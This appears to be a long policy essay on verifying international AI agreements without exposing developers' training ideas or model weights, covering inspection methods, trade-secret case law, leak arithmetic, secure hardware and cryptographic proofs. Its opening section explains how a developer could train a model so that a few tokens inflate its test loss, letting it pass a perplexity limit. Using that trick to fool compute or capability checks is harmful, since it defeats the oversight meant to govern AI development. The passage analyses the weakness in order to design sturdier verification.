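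Anyone would notice that trick, but milder versions would also work. Suppose the agreement forbids models with a loss below 0.76, and a developer has one at 0.70. The developer trains the model to give one token in every hundred, perhaps in a rare style of formatting, a probability 10,000 times too low. Each of these tokens adds ln 10,000, or about 9.2, to the total loss, so the average loss rises by about 0.09, to 0.79. The model then appears to comply, and its users may never notice a difference.

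#### Would closing the gap require more exposure?

Some countermeasures would expose very little, because they can run inside the trusted machine and would give the verifier only a few more numbers. The program could report the median loss as well as the average, because spoiling one token in a hundred hardly changes the median. It could also train the model briefly on ordinary text, which might undo the trick, and then measure the loss again.

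Larsen and colleagues doubt that such methods would always be enough. A developer might train on data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to undo. It might also train its models to predict several tokens at once or fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token, which could legitimately raise their loss on the usual test. An auditor has to understand the training method to tell a trick from a real change. Larsen and colleagues would therefore have technically competent auditors read the pretraining algorithms and datasets, unless the agreement is to rely on the companies' good faith.

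What inspectors need to see depends on how certain the verifier wants to be. A few extra numbers are enough to catch crude cheating, but ruling out clever cheating takes a code review, which removes most of the secrecy that made perplexity attractive. Larsen and colleagues favour a limit anyway, because they expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard over time. Kaplan would track other things alongside loss, including a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Testers can measure the first two by running the finished model. To measure the effect on research, they would probably have to study how the developer works, which would expose the developer's ideas as much as resident evaluators would.

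A limit on perplexity would also make developers' secrets more valuable, because engineers would keep finding better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues warn that others could steal these methods or learn them through leaks, and that a developer that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. They would therefore prefer to limit algorithmic progress in pretraining as well, but then inspectors would again have to check a rule about algorithms.

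### Comparing the methods

The table shows what each method can expose if nobody takes special measures to hide what the inspectors are checking.

| Method | What the developer must provide | Ideas exposed | Artifacts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to a data hall | access to chips, cabling and seals | few, mostly from screens and conversations | almost none without network taps |
| Code review | training programs and settings | most of the training recipe | code, if inspectors can copy it |
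| Rerunning parts of a training run | saved weights, data, code and settings | the training recipe | weights and part of the dataset |
| Questioning a model | answers to test questions | hints about architecture and future products | answers, useful for distillation in large numbers |
| Testing a model after extra training | a copy of the weights to retrain | hints about architecture and future products | weights, if the testers run the training |
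| Interviews | time with staff | whatever the questions touch on | almost none |
| Resident evaluators | daily access to staff and models | recipe, plans, failed experiments and tacit knowledge | any files they can open and copy |
| Perplexity score alone | a trusted machine with the base model | the pace of progress in pretraining | none, if only the score leaves the machine |
| Perplexity score with a full audit | base model, pretraining code and data | most of the pretraining recipe | dataset and weights, if auditors can copy them |

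## Why a learned idea cannot be taken back

An inspector who spends a week reading training code at a developer's office can hand back every page of notes and still know how the developer trains its models. If the developer later decides it showed too much, it can ask the inspector to keep quiet, but it can't take the knowledge back or check who else has learned it.

### What happens once an inspector knows

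Suppose DeepSeek had kept its fix for loss spikes secret, and an inspector read about it during a code review. Guards at the gate can search the inspector's bag and laptop, but they can't check whether the inspector noticed or understood the fix. Asking doesn't help much, since a dishonest inspector will lie and an honest one may not know which details matter. Nobody can erase the inspector's memory afterwards either, so the developer can get at most a promise.

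An inspector could break a promise of secrecy in one conversation. An engineer at a rival laboratory who heard DeepSeek's fix described in a sentence could write new code for it and test it. The new code would contain no lines from the original, so comparing the two would not reveal any copying. DeepSeek would still have its own code, so it would not notice anything missing.

An inspector can also pass on an idea without meaning to. In 1976 a federal judge in New York ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from "He's So Fine", an earlier hit by the Chiffons. A former inspector who suggests a data mixture to a laboratory at home may likewise believe the idea is their own. The court could compare two melodies, but in the inspector's case there may be no record to check.

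If the developer later learns that a rival is using the same method, this is weak evidence of a leak, because the rival may have found it independently. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an inspector passed the idea on. A rival that received it would use it within a year 90 percent of the time, and a rival that didn't would find and use it anyway 60 percent of the time. Seeing the rival use it then raises the chance of a leak from 10 percent to only about 14 percent. The evidence is weaker still in more active fields, where rivals are more likely to find the idea themselves.

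### Knowing what works and what fails

A rival can benefit from learning that a method works, even without learning how. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities. DeepSeek may already have been working on such a model, and American agencies accuse it of having used distillation, so the dates don't show how much the announcement helped. But from September every developer knew that the approach was worth investing in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. An inspector could likewise tell a rival that a method is worth investing in before it appears in any product.

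Knowing what fails is useful too. If exactly one of five approaches works, each test costs $10 million, and a rival tries them in random order, the rival will need three tests on average, for $30 million. If it knows which approach works, it needs one test. If it knows only that a particular approach fails, it needs 2.5 tests on average and saves $5 million, even though it hasn't learned any method.

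Misuse of this negative knowledge is even harder to prove than misuse of a method. A rival that adopts a method has a program that uses it, but skipping a failed experiment leaves no such evidence. An investigator would have to explain why the rival never ran the test, which it might have skipped for many other reasons.

### Stolen weights cannot be recalled either

A stolen artifact, such as a weight file, is as irretrievable as a learned idea. A thief who has copied the file to a computer abroad can make any number of further copies. Even if the thief promises to delete them and demonstrates the deletion of one, the developer can't be sure that it was the last. Ideas and artifacts differ in what the developer can do before the loss, and in what it can find out and prove afterwards.

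A developer can stop a weight file at the site boundary, but an inspector who has learned an idea leaves with it. Theft of weights is also easier to notice, because servers can record who opened a file, how much data left and where it went. A skilled thief may delete or avoid these records, but the developer at least knows what to look for. When an authorised inspector reads a page of code, the record looks the same whether they forget it or later describe it to a rival.

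Theft of a model's weights is also easier to prove than theft of an idea. Two models trained separately start from different random weights, and most of their weights remain practically unrelated. If investigators compared a million weights in matching positions, the correlation between two such models would typically be around 0.001 (1/√1,000,000). An exact copy would score 1, and a lightly retrained copy would still score close to 1. Thieves can disguise a file by reordering the units within each layer, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, but investigators can try to recover the matching order.

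Checking whether a model was stolen requires access to the suspect weight file, which a state running a stolen model in a closed military data centre would not give. Mutual inspections could help, because a machine that both sides trust could compare the two weight files and report only a similarity score. It could not do the same for ideas, because two developers may legitimately have the same idea.

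The remaining difference is that a stolen model goes out of date faster than a learned idea. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, while better methods have made each operation roughly three times as effective every year. At that combined rate of about 15-fold a year, a stolen model would have about a quarter of the effective computation of a new leading model after six months, and about a fifteenth after twelve. A rival that had instead learned a method for halving the cost of training could still use it in the next year's training run, on newer chips.

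This difference is less dependable than the others. A minor training trick can be obsolete within weeks, well before the model trained with it. Nevo also pointed out that a stolen model can cause a disaster even if it isn't the latest one. But for a state competing to build the best models, a good idea will often stay useful longer than a copy of any one model.

### Measuring the loss as a head start

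When an idea leaks, the developer loses the time for which it would otherwise have been the only one using it. That time ends when rivals work out the idea for themselves or when something better replaces it, whichever happens first. Let a be the monthly rate at which rivals find the idea and b the monthly rate at which it becomes obsolete. If both rates are constant and the two events are independent, the chance that the idea still gives an advantage t months after an inspection is

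e<sup>−at</sup> × e<sup>−bt</sup> = e<sup>−(a+b)t</sup>

Adding this up over all future months gives the average remaining head start:

1/(a + b)

For example, if rivals would take 12 months on average to find an idea and the idea would take 18 months on average to become obsolete, then a = 1/12 and b = 1/18, and the average head start is 7.2 months. The head start is shorter than either mean because either event can end it. In 60 percent of cases, rivals would find the idea before it became obsolete.

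These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured a or b for AI ideas. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Average time until rivals find it | Average time until it is obsolete | Average head start lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18 months | 2.6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 7.2 months |
| 36 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 18 months |

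An idea that outsiders can guess from the finished product belongs near the top of the table, while a subtle training trick that they cannot detect might belong near the bottom.

The formula assumes that the rival can use the idea immediately. If rebuilding takes three months, the rival gains only if the idea still gives an advantage by then, and the average loss in the 7.2-month example falls to about 4.7 months. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the inspector passes the idea on, the expected loss falls below half a month. A developer might accept that for one idea and one visit, but not for dozens of ideas and a visit every month.

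Constant rates also imply that a method the developer has used for two years has the same expected head start left as one it found yesterday. But if several laboratories are already working on the same problem, the method may be close to being discovered by one of them, and a leak then does less harm than the formula suggests.

It is also doubtful that discovery by rivals and obsolescence are independent, because a burst of research may help rivals find an idea and also produce its replacement. If the two tend to come early or late together, the average head start is longer than the formula gives. In the extreme case where obsolescence always takes one and a half times as long as discovery by rivals, the average head start in the example is 12 months instead of 7.2.

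#### How fast do AI ideas spread and age?

There is little recent evidence on either rate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how long individual ideas last. The four months between o1 and R1 are one data point for an idea whose existence was public.

The optimizer Muon is an example of how long it takes to put an idea to use. Keller Jordan and collaborators described it publicly in December 2024. Two months later, in February 2025, Moonshot had tested it at scale and reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW to train language models. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4-Pro, its largest model, which appeared in April 2026, sixteen months after the public description. Because anyone could read about Muon, these dates don't show how long rivals would have needed to invent it.

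The 7.2 months roughly matches the average pace of progress from 2012 to 2023, at which a developer that lacked one idea worth a factor of two would have needed about eight months to catch up. One idea can be worth far more or less than a factor of two, and progress may be faster now. If AI systems doubled both a and b by speeding up research, every head start in the table would be half as long.

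### What American law offers

Many leading AI developers are American, so American law shows what they can do when someone misuses a secret. It doesn't exempt memorised information. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), insurance agents had moved to a competitor and approached their old employer's clients. The Supreme Court of Washington held that it made no difference whether an agent had taken the client list on paper or remembered it. In principle, then, an inspector who passes on a memorised training recipe is in no better legal position than one who passes on a photograph of it.

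In practice, court orders protect artifacts better than ideas. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016, allows a court in extraordinary circumstances to seize property, such as a laptop, to stop a secret from spreading. A court can't seize a memory, and although it can forbid someone to use what they remember, it can't easily tell whether they obey. The Act also doesn't treat independent discovery as improper, so a rival with a plausible record of its own research has a defence.

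Some courts have therefore tried to keep people out of jobs where they would use the knowledge. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a manager who knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for sports drinks moved to Quaker, which owned Gatorade. The federal appeals court in Chicago accepted that he could hardly do the new job without relying on what he knew, even if he tried not to. Lawyers call this reasoning inevitable disclosure. The court upheld an order that kept him out of the job until May 1995, about six months after he resigned. The person still remembers the information when such an order ends, but by then it may be out of date. This approach is reasonable for a year's marketing plan and might also be for an idea with a short head start.

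The Defend Trade Secrets Act limits such orders. Under it, a federal court may not prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions it sets must be based on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, goes further. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a California court rejected inevitable disclosure in 2002 because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into bans on working for competitors. Another held in 2010 that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation.

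Contracts can further weaken protection for remembered ideas. Some confidentiality agreements between technology companies contain a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff retain in their "unaided memory", usually provided that they didn't memorise it for that purpose. Companies like these clauses because they remove doubt about whether an engineer who has seen a partner's plans can still work on a similar product. In an agreement with inspectors, a residuals clause would leave artifacts protected but let the inspectors use many of the ideas they remember.

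#### When a government discloses a secret

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered what the owner of a trade secret loses when it is disclosed. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and objected to a law that let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court accepted that a trade secret can be property because its owner has the right to exclude others from it. The owner loses that right once others are allowed to have or use the data.

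The decision allowed Monsanto to seek compensation for only some of its data. From 1972 to 1978 the law had promised confidentiality, so breaking that promise could be a taking of property, for which the government has to pay. Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew that the agency might use or disclose it, so they could not expect confidentiality. If the same reasoning applies to AI inspections, developers would probably have a better claim under a law that promises to keep their secrets than under one that warns them of disclosure. Even a successful claim would bring them only money and would not restore their power to exclude others from the secret.

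A company that discloses an idea to one inspector who is bound to secrecy keeps its right to exclude others from using it. But if the inspector breaks that duty and the idea becomes generally known, even companies that had nothing to do with the leak can use it.

#### Proving that a rival used the secret

Someone who sues a company over a stolen secret normally has to show that the company acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. Beck Reed Riden expect the use of an AI secret to be especially hard to show, because the relevant details are internal and even developers can't fully explain what gives a model a particular ability. Courts in earlier technology cases accepted indirect evidence:

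- In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the two companies' programs had identical quirks and bugs, which suggested copied code.
- In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a new company demonstrated advanced self-driving cars ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day there. WeRide's expert thought it impossible to develop them independently so quickly. The new company had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place.

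The first kind of evidence mostly reveals copied artifacts, since a rival that writes its own version of an idea will introduce its own bugs. The second could reveal copied ideas, but only large ones. If rivals independently find a certain kind of training trick after 12 months on average, at a constant rate, they have about a 17 percent chance of finding it within any given ten weeks, so a court could not rule out independent discovery.

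A company that proves misuse may not recover any money either. A jury found that the defendants had misappropriated trade secrets from Trinseo, a chemical company, and awarded it more than $75 million. The trial judge threw out the damages but permanently restrained the defendants. In January, a federal appeals court upheld both decisions in an opinion by Ramirez (2026).

### Three American cases from 2026

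#### xAI and OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, after eight xAI employees left for OpenAI. xAI alleged that one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, had uploaded all of its source code to a personal cloud account. Although she allowed xAI to try again, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because the allegations concerned the employees. xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal secrets or that the employees used them at OpenAI (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*).

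The second attempt relied on something much closer to an idea, a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him (Stempel, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other later stages of training and wanted to hear what Li knew. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. She called discussing previous work "a routine part of the hiring process" and held that asking about it does not by itself suggest an attempt to extract secrets (quoted in MLex, *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI*, 2026).

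OpenAI says that it never acquired xAI's secrets and that Li never worked for it. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing. The ruling shows that an owner needs more than a conversation and a motive to support a claim. It doesn't decide whether Li's presentation contained a secret, or give anyone who hears a secret in an interview the right to use it. A developer suing over an inspection would start from a weaker position than xAI, because the agreement might send inspectors specifically to ask about training methods.

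Beck Reed Riden point out that xAI had obtained an early temporary order keeping Li out of OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its files. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, and because Li never started work, xAI had no basis for arguing that he had used the files there. The order probably protected the artifacts, but it later left xAI with less to allege against OpenAI.

#### Apple and OpenAI

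Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July over secrets about consumer devices. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) makes its most detailed allegations about artifacts. It alleges that the engineer Chang Liu kept a work laptop after leaving for OpenAI, used a bug to get into Apple's network and downloaded dozens of confidential files. Apple supports this with server records and messages left on another work laptop. The records also helped to clear the few other users affected by the bug, who Apple says don't appear to have taken anything.

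Apple also alleges that former employees used what they knew to help OpenAI develop hardware, and that OpenAI got one of Apple's partners to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique. The technique is an idea, but the alleged use of it involved an outside company that knew Apple's methods. A laboratory can use another developer's training trick on its own chips without such a partner, so there may be no one outside the laboratory to recognise the trick.

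OpenAI denies the accusations and says in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets. It has since similarly accused a former employee of sending more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple says it could not find any confidential OpenAI information.

The court's strongest preliminary orders concern files and devices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes an order of 13 October in which Judge Edward Davila required the defendants to hand over copies they had already made of devices, along with guides and scripts for interviewing job candidates from Apple. He agreed that logs and other traces on the devices might be lost. But he refused to order early disclosure of all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and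 batteries, because he thought such disclosure belonged in the ordinary later stages of the case.

Someone looking for a stolen idea would want to see that research, because the idea may have left no trace on the devices. But the search would also expose much of what OpenAI had invented itself. The defendants complained that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files, and Davila thought the complaint was not entirely frivolous. Experts disagree even when they have the devices. Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used a secret file in March 2026, while the defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform.

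At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple a preliminary injunction, and OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). Two days later he approved an agreement that made the injunction unnecessary. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that the defendants may not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, and that within 14 days they must give Apple's expert copies of devices and accounts containing it. As of 23 October, no court had decided whether anyone took a trade secret.

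The expert can find a file on a laptop, and the parties can arrange for its removal. But Apple has to rely on the promise not to use anything the former employees remember. Apple at least has a court nearby that can punish a broken promise and order further searches. Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) quotes Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who distinguishes between hiring hundreds of Apple's staff, which California allows, and using documents they took, which would be a problem for OpenAI.

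#### CreateAI and Bot Auto

*What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes a Texas case about self-driving truck secrets that new technology had overtaken. CreateAI had developed methods for labelling huge amounts of road data. People marked the objects and hazards in each image so that separate neural networks could learn to recognise them. CreateAI later gave up its American trucking business and moved into entertainment. Its former chief executive founded Bot Auto, which CreateAI accused of taking its technology.

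Bot Auto used a transformer, which needed only one network and could learn with far less manual labelling. A witness who had worked for both companies called the material about the older networks "intrinsically incompatible" with the new design. Both companies sorted some things into "red" and "green" classes, but the court did not think this showed that Bot Auto had copied CreateAI's much more detailed system. On 15 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant a temporary injunction.

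This is the case in the head-start calculation where obsolescence comes first. CreateAI's labelling methods may have been expensive to develop and well hidden, but a competitor with a transformer had little use for them. An AI developer's best secrets could lose their value in the same way if they concern a kind of model that nobody builds any more.

Brown stresses that the court was reviewing a preliminary decision and did not announce a rule that obsolete secrets lose protection. The court also had other grounds, including that CreateAI had revealed to investors where the sensors on its trucks were and had not shown irreparable harm. Bot Auto (2025) argued in its appeal brief that harm could hardly be irreparable when CreateAI was trying to license its alleged secrets for money. That argument would be weaker against AI developers, which rarely license their best training methods to competitors.

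### When the learner is an official

In all three cases, both sides were companies that an American court could order to produce records and stop using a secret. A treaty inspector may be a foreign official or work for an international body, and the laboratory that benefits may be in another country.

American courts generally can't hear claims against foreign states, with exceptions such as some commercial activities. An owner might instead try to block imports of products made with the stolen secret. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on importing railway wheels from China because the manufacturer had used stolen American secrets. But the same court ruled in 2015 that the agency responsible for such bans has no power over data sent electronically, which would exclude an AI model that customers use over the internet.

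The Chemical Weapons Convention is the main precedent for handling an inspector's breach of confidence. Its inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats while in the host country, and they keep it afterwards for their official acts. Passing a trade secret to a company back home is arguably not an official act, but by then the inspector may be out of reach of the host's courts.

The convention's Confidentiality Annex deals with breaches directly:

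- The head of the inspecting organisation has to investigate when there is enough indication of a breach, and to discipline staff who broke their duty.
- In serious cases, the head may waive an inspector's immunity so that a court can act.
- The organisation itself is not liable for breaches by its staff.
- A special commission considers disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation.

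All of this requires evidence of a breach, which a copied file or an email to a competitor might provide but an unrecorded conversation probably won't. Discipline also has little effect on someone who has already left the organisation. Staff must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, longer than most of the head starts in the table. But former inspectors, like former employees, can say that they thought of an idea themselves.

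If states inspected each other directly, there would be no neutral head to investigate or waive immunity. That would fall to the inspector's own government, which might have asked for the information. The host could expel inspectors or threaten to take information from the other side's sites in return. It would still need to be fairly sure of the leak, since a false accusation could wreck the agreement.

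The United States dealt with part of the liability problem when it put the chemical weapons treaty into domestic law in 1998. American companies can sue their own government for compensation if international inspectors take their property, including secret business information. A company has to make a basic case that inspectors took or divulged the information without authorisation, and the government then has to disprove it.

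An AI treaty could come with a similar law. The burden of proof would matter most for ideas, because the government would usually be no better able than the developer to show whether a rival had discovered a method independently. The government would therefore have to pay for some leaks that never happened, unless courts required the developer to present a strong case at the start. To set the amount, courts would also need to estimate how long the developer would otherwise have kept the idea secret.

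## Protections that suit each kind of secret

A developer has to protect an idea before an inspector sees it, because neither a court nor a treaty body can make the inspector forget it. The developer can still protect an artifact, such as a weight file, after an inspector has looked at it, by preventing the inspector from leaving with a copy.

Governments already examine some companies' secret source code this way. Harack and colleagues point to Microsoft and Huawei, which let officials read code in tightly controlled rooms. Such a room can keep the code from leaving, but officials still leave with what they learned from it.

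A company can also set different levels of security for the two kinds of secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reasonably choose the fourth of their five levels for its weights and only the second for its ideas if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights. A developer that expects inspectors to read its code might want the higher level for its ideas instead.

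### Keeping artifacts on site

The simplest way to protect a weight file is to leave it where it is and inspect it there. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose confining weights to the data centre that trained them, or to a few others, and estimate that the necessary security would take one to five years to build. This would also help the verifier, which could monitor every use of a model that exists in only a few known places.

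Some checks require moving files, such as rerunning part of a training run on a machine that both sides trust, which needs the developer's weights and data. Harack and colleagues suggest using a neutral data centre with an air gap, meaning it has no connection to the outside world. Couriers would bring the encrypted files and the decryption keys separately. An air gap is hard to achieve because radio signals, sounds and staff can all carry information out. The air gap also makes the building hard to monitor, since the monitoring equipment has to send its readings out.

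A data centre that stays connected can encrypt everything that leaves it with two keys, one held by the developer and one by the verifier. Neither side can read a file alone, and a thief who copies one would need both keys to read it.

Encryption of this kind protects files in storage and in transit. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them, so somebody still has to guard the machines during the check. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the data centre's memory if someone attacks the building. They also warned in 2025 that nobody believed any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with skilled hackers.

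### Caps on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a large file, but a thief can shrink the file first. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to about one bit each, then retrain the model to repair the damage. At 1 megabit a second, a trillion weights would then take less than 12 days to send instead of 93.

A busy data centre also needs a higher cap. From published figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 chips sends out about 17 kilobytes of text a second. A hundred such groups would need 13.6 megabits a second, enough to carry the compressed weights out in about 20 hours. If the operator also compressed the text, from 17 bits per token to one, the cap could be 17 times lower and the theft would take two weeks.

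A data centre used only for inspections has no customers, so its cap on outgoing data can be far stricter. With a cap of 1,000 bits per inspection, a thief would need a billion inspections to get the compressed weights, but only 16 to get a 300-word training recipe of 16,000 bits. The cap also doesn't limit what an inspector remembers.

### Letting a program read the secrets

To keep an inspector from remembering an idea, the developer can have a program read the code instead. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that people can inspect a program down to the last byte and confirm that it keeps and sends nothing beyond what the job requires, which nobody can do with a human inspector.

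The program can run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs agreed code and hides the data from the machine's operator. The chip can also produce a certificate showing that the result came from running the agreed program on the given data, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) summarizes as Output = Program(Input).

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and forbids certain documents in the training data. A check could go like this:

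1. During training, the developer gives the verifier commitments to its code, data and saved weights.
2. Both sides read the checking program and agree on it.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with a short code computed from the program, using a secret key built into the hardware. The signature shows that a genuine chip has loaded the agreed program, and the random number shows that the signature isn't an old one.
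4. The developer sends in its files in encrypted form. The program checks them against the commitments, adds up the operations and searches for the forbidden documents.
5. The program gives one yes-or-no answer for each rule, and the machine deletes everything else.

Short secrets need extra care at the first step. A developer usually commits to a file by computing its hash, a short code that changes completely if the file changes at all. Nobody can guess a terabyte of weights, so a plain hash of them is safe to hand over. But a settings file may have only a million plausible versions, and a rival could hash them all on a laptop in about a second and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by mixing a long random number into the file before hashing it.

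A program can also measure what an algorithm achieves without revealing how it works. Harack and colleagues propose small experiments in which a secret algorithm trains models on known data, so the verifier can estimate how performance grows with computing power. This would help set limits on computation, which is hard to do without knowing how efficient each developer's methods are. The verifier would learn that a developer has, say, a fourfold efficiency advantage. Rivals would learn from this that there is a method worth looking for, but not how it works.

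### How far to trust protected chips

Trusted execution environments are already commercial products. NVIDIA has built them into its AI chips since the H100, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines that have them. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks others could use the same approach at scale today.

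He limits this optimism to data of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, because the chip-makers did not design their protection to withstand a great power. I doubt an AI treaty could rely on that limit. A leading commercial model may matter to its government as much as many state secrets do, and the other party may well be a great power.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) lists attacks that infer secrets from how long operations take or from the order in which a program uses memory. There are ways to hide that order, and careful programming removes some of the other clues. Harack and colleagues add that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data under certain conditions, even when the chip's protection is switched on. Inspectors might clamp much faster sensors to a developer's chips, so the developer would want to keep those sensors away from the machine that does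 the checking.

Both sides also have to trust whoever made the chip. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) assumes that everyone trusts the manufacturer, for instance Intel or NVIDIA. That is reasonable between two American hospitals, but a Chinese verifier would have to accept that an American company had put no backdoors in its chips and had kept the secret keys safe. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach, and say that states may have to replace insecure chips.

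For these reasons, Harack and colleagues would run the checks in a neutral data centre that both sides have examined and continue to watch, so that neither has the chips to itself. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a data centre both sides could trust would take one to six years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of their paper still warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

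### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, you could convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You then say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 rounds, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

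Computer scientists can do something similar with calculations. They turn a program into a huge set of equations, and the developer proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. A developer could in principle prove that training stayed under the ceiling without revealing its settings, and the verifier would not need to trust any chip except its own. The proof covers only the files the developer committed to, so the verifier still needs other evidence that the developer used those files.

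The obstacle is computing time. Duddu and He report that running a language model privately with cryptography, including zero-knowledge proofs, takes hundreds of seconds per token. At 100 seconds per token, a test of 10,000 questions with 100-token answers would take more than three years if the machine handled one token at a time. In 2025, Harack and colleagues considered such proofs impractical at scale and were unsure whether most questions about AI rules could be put in a suitable form.

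Researchers are looking for cryptographic proofs that take less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the record of all the intermediate values a model computes to reach an answer. If a developer misreports the answer, that record must contain a contradiction. The method is meant to catch false answers, but an inspection also needs to protect the model, which the developer wants to keep secret.

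| Method | What both sides have to trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | that the developer committed to the files it really used | minutes for a terabyte | in everyday use |
| Trusted execution environment | the chip's maker and the building's guards | low enough for cloud companies to offer it | ready for commercial data, doubtful against states |
| Zero-knowledge proof | the mathematics, and the commitment | up to hundreds of seconds per token | impractical for large models |

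### What twenty answers can give away

All these methods hide the developer's files, but the verifier still gets the answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so twenty answers carry at most 20 bits. That is far too little for stealing weights, since a terabyte would take 400 billion inspections at 20 bits each.

With ideas, 20 bits can be a lot. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2<sup>20</sup> possible combinations, or 1,048,576, so they can single out one recipe from a list of about a million. The list might come from six choices:

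| Choice | Options | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 4 | 2 |
| Peak learning rate | 16 | 4 |
| Shape of the learning-rate schedule | 8 | 3 |
| Number of experts in each layer | 8 | 3 |
| Share of computer code in the data | 16 | 4 |
| Share of mathematics in the data | 16 | 4 |
| All six together | 1,048,576 | 20 |

An inspector who may ask anything could narrow a list of about a million possible recipes by asking questions such as "Is the peak learning rate above 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup>?", each chosen to halve the number that remain. Ten answers would leave 1,024 recipes, and twenty would leave one. This works only if the true recipe is on the list, so it can't identify a method that no outsider has thought of, although puzzling answers might suggest that the developer has found something new.

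The two sides therefore need to agree on the questions before the program reads any files, and allow no follow-ups. Otherwise an inspector who found out that a developer used an unfamiliar optimizer could use every remaining question to ask about it. The developer also has to be able to read the questions and refuse any that aren't about a rule. Without that right, an inspector could number the million recipes and write twenty questions in advance, each asking for one binary digit of the number assigned to the developer's recipe.

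Questions about rules reveal much less, because the verifier can usually guess the answers. An answer that the verifier expected with probability p carries −log<sub>2</sub> p bits of information. If the verifier thought a developer was 95 percent likely to comply with each of twenty independent rules, and the developer complied with all of them, the answers would together carry about 1.5 bits. They wouldn't reveal much about the recipe unless the rules were about training methods.

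The developer should also count answers over the whole life of the agreement, since twenty new yes-or-no questions every month can reveal up to 240 bits a year. A loss reported as 0.760 takes about 10 bits, but computers often store such a number in 64, and a dishonest program could hide several settings in the other 54. The program should therefore round its results. It should also always take the same time to finish, because a delay can carry information.

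Harack and colleagues point out that the verifier could learn a good deal about the developer's code from a set of programs that each look for a particular algorithm, so the developer would refuse them. But the verifier may not want to explain its checks fully, for the same reason that it keeps its test questions secret. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth over this, and don't know how it would end. As one compromise, they suggest making the checking system public and keeping only the test material secret. The developer could then see, without seeing the verifier's list, that the program can report only whether the training data contains something on it.

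### A closed facility for human assessors

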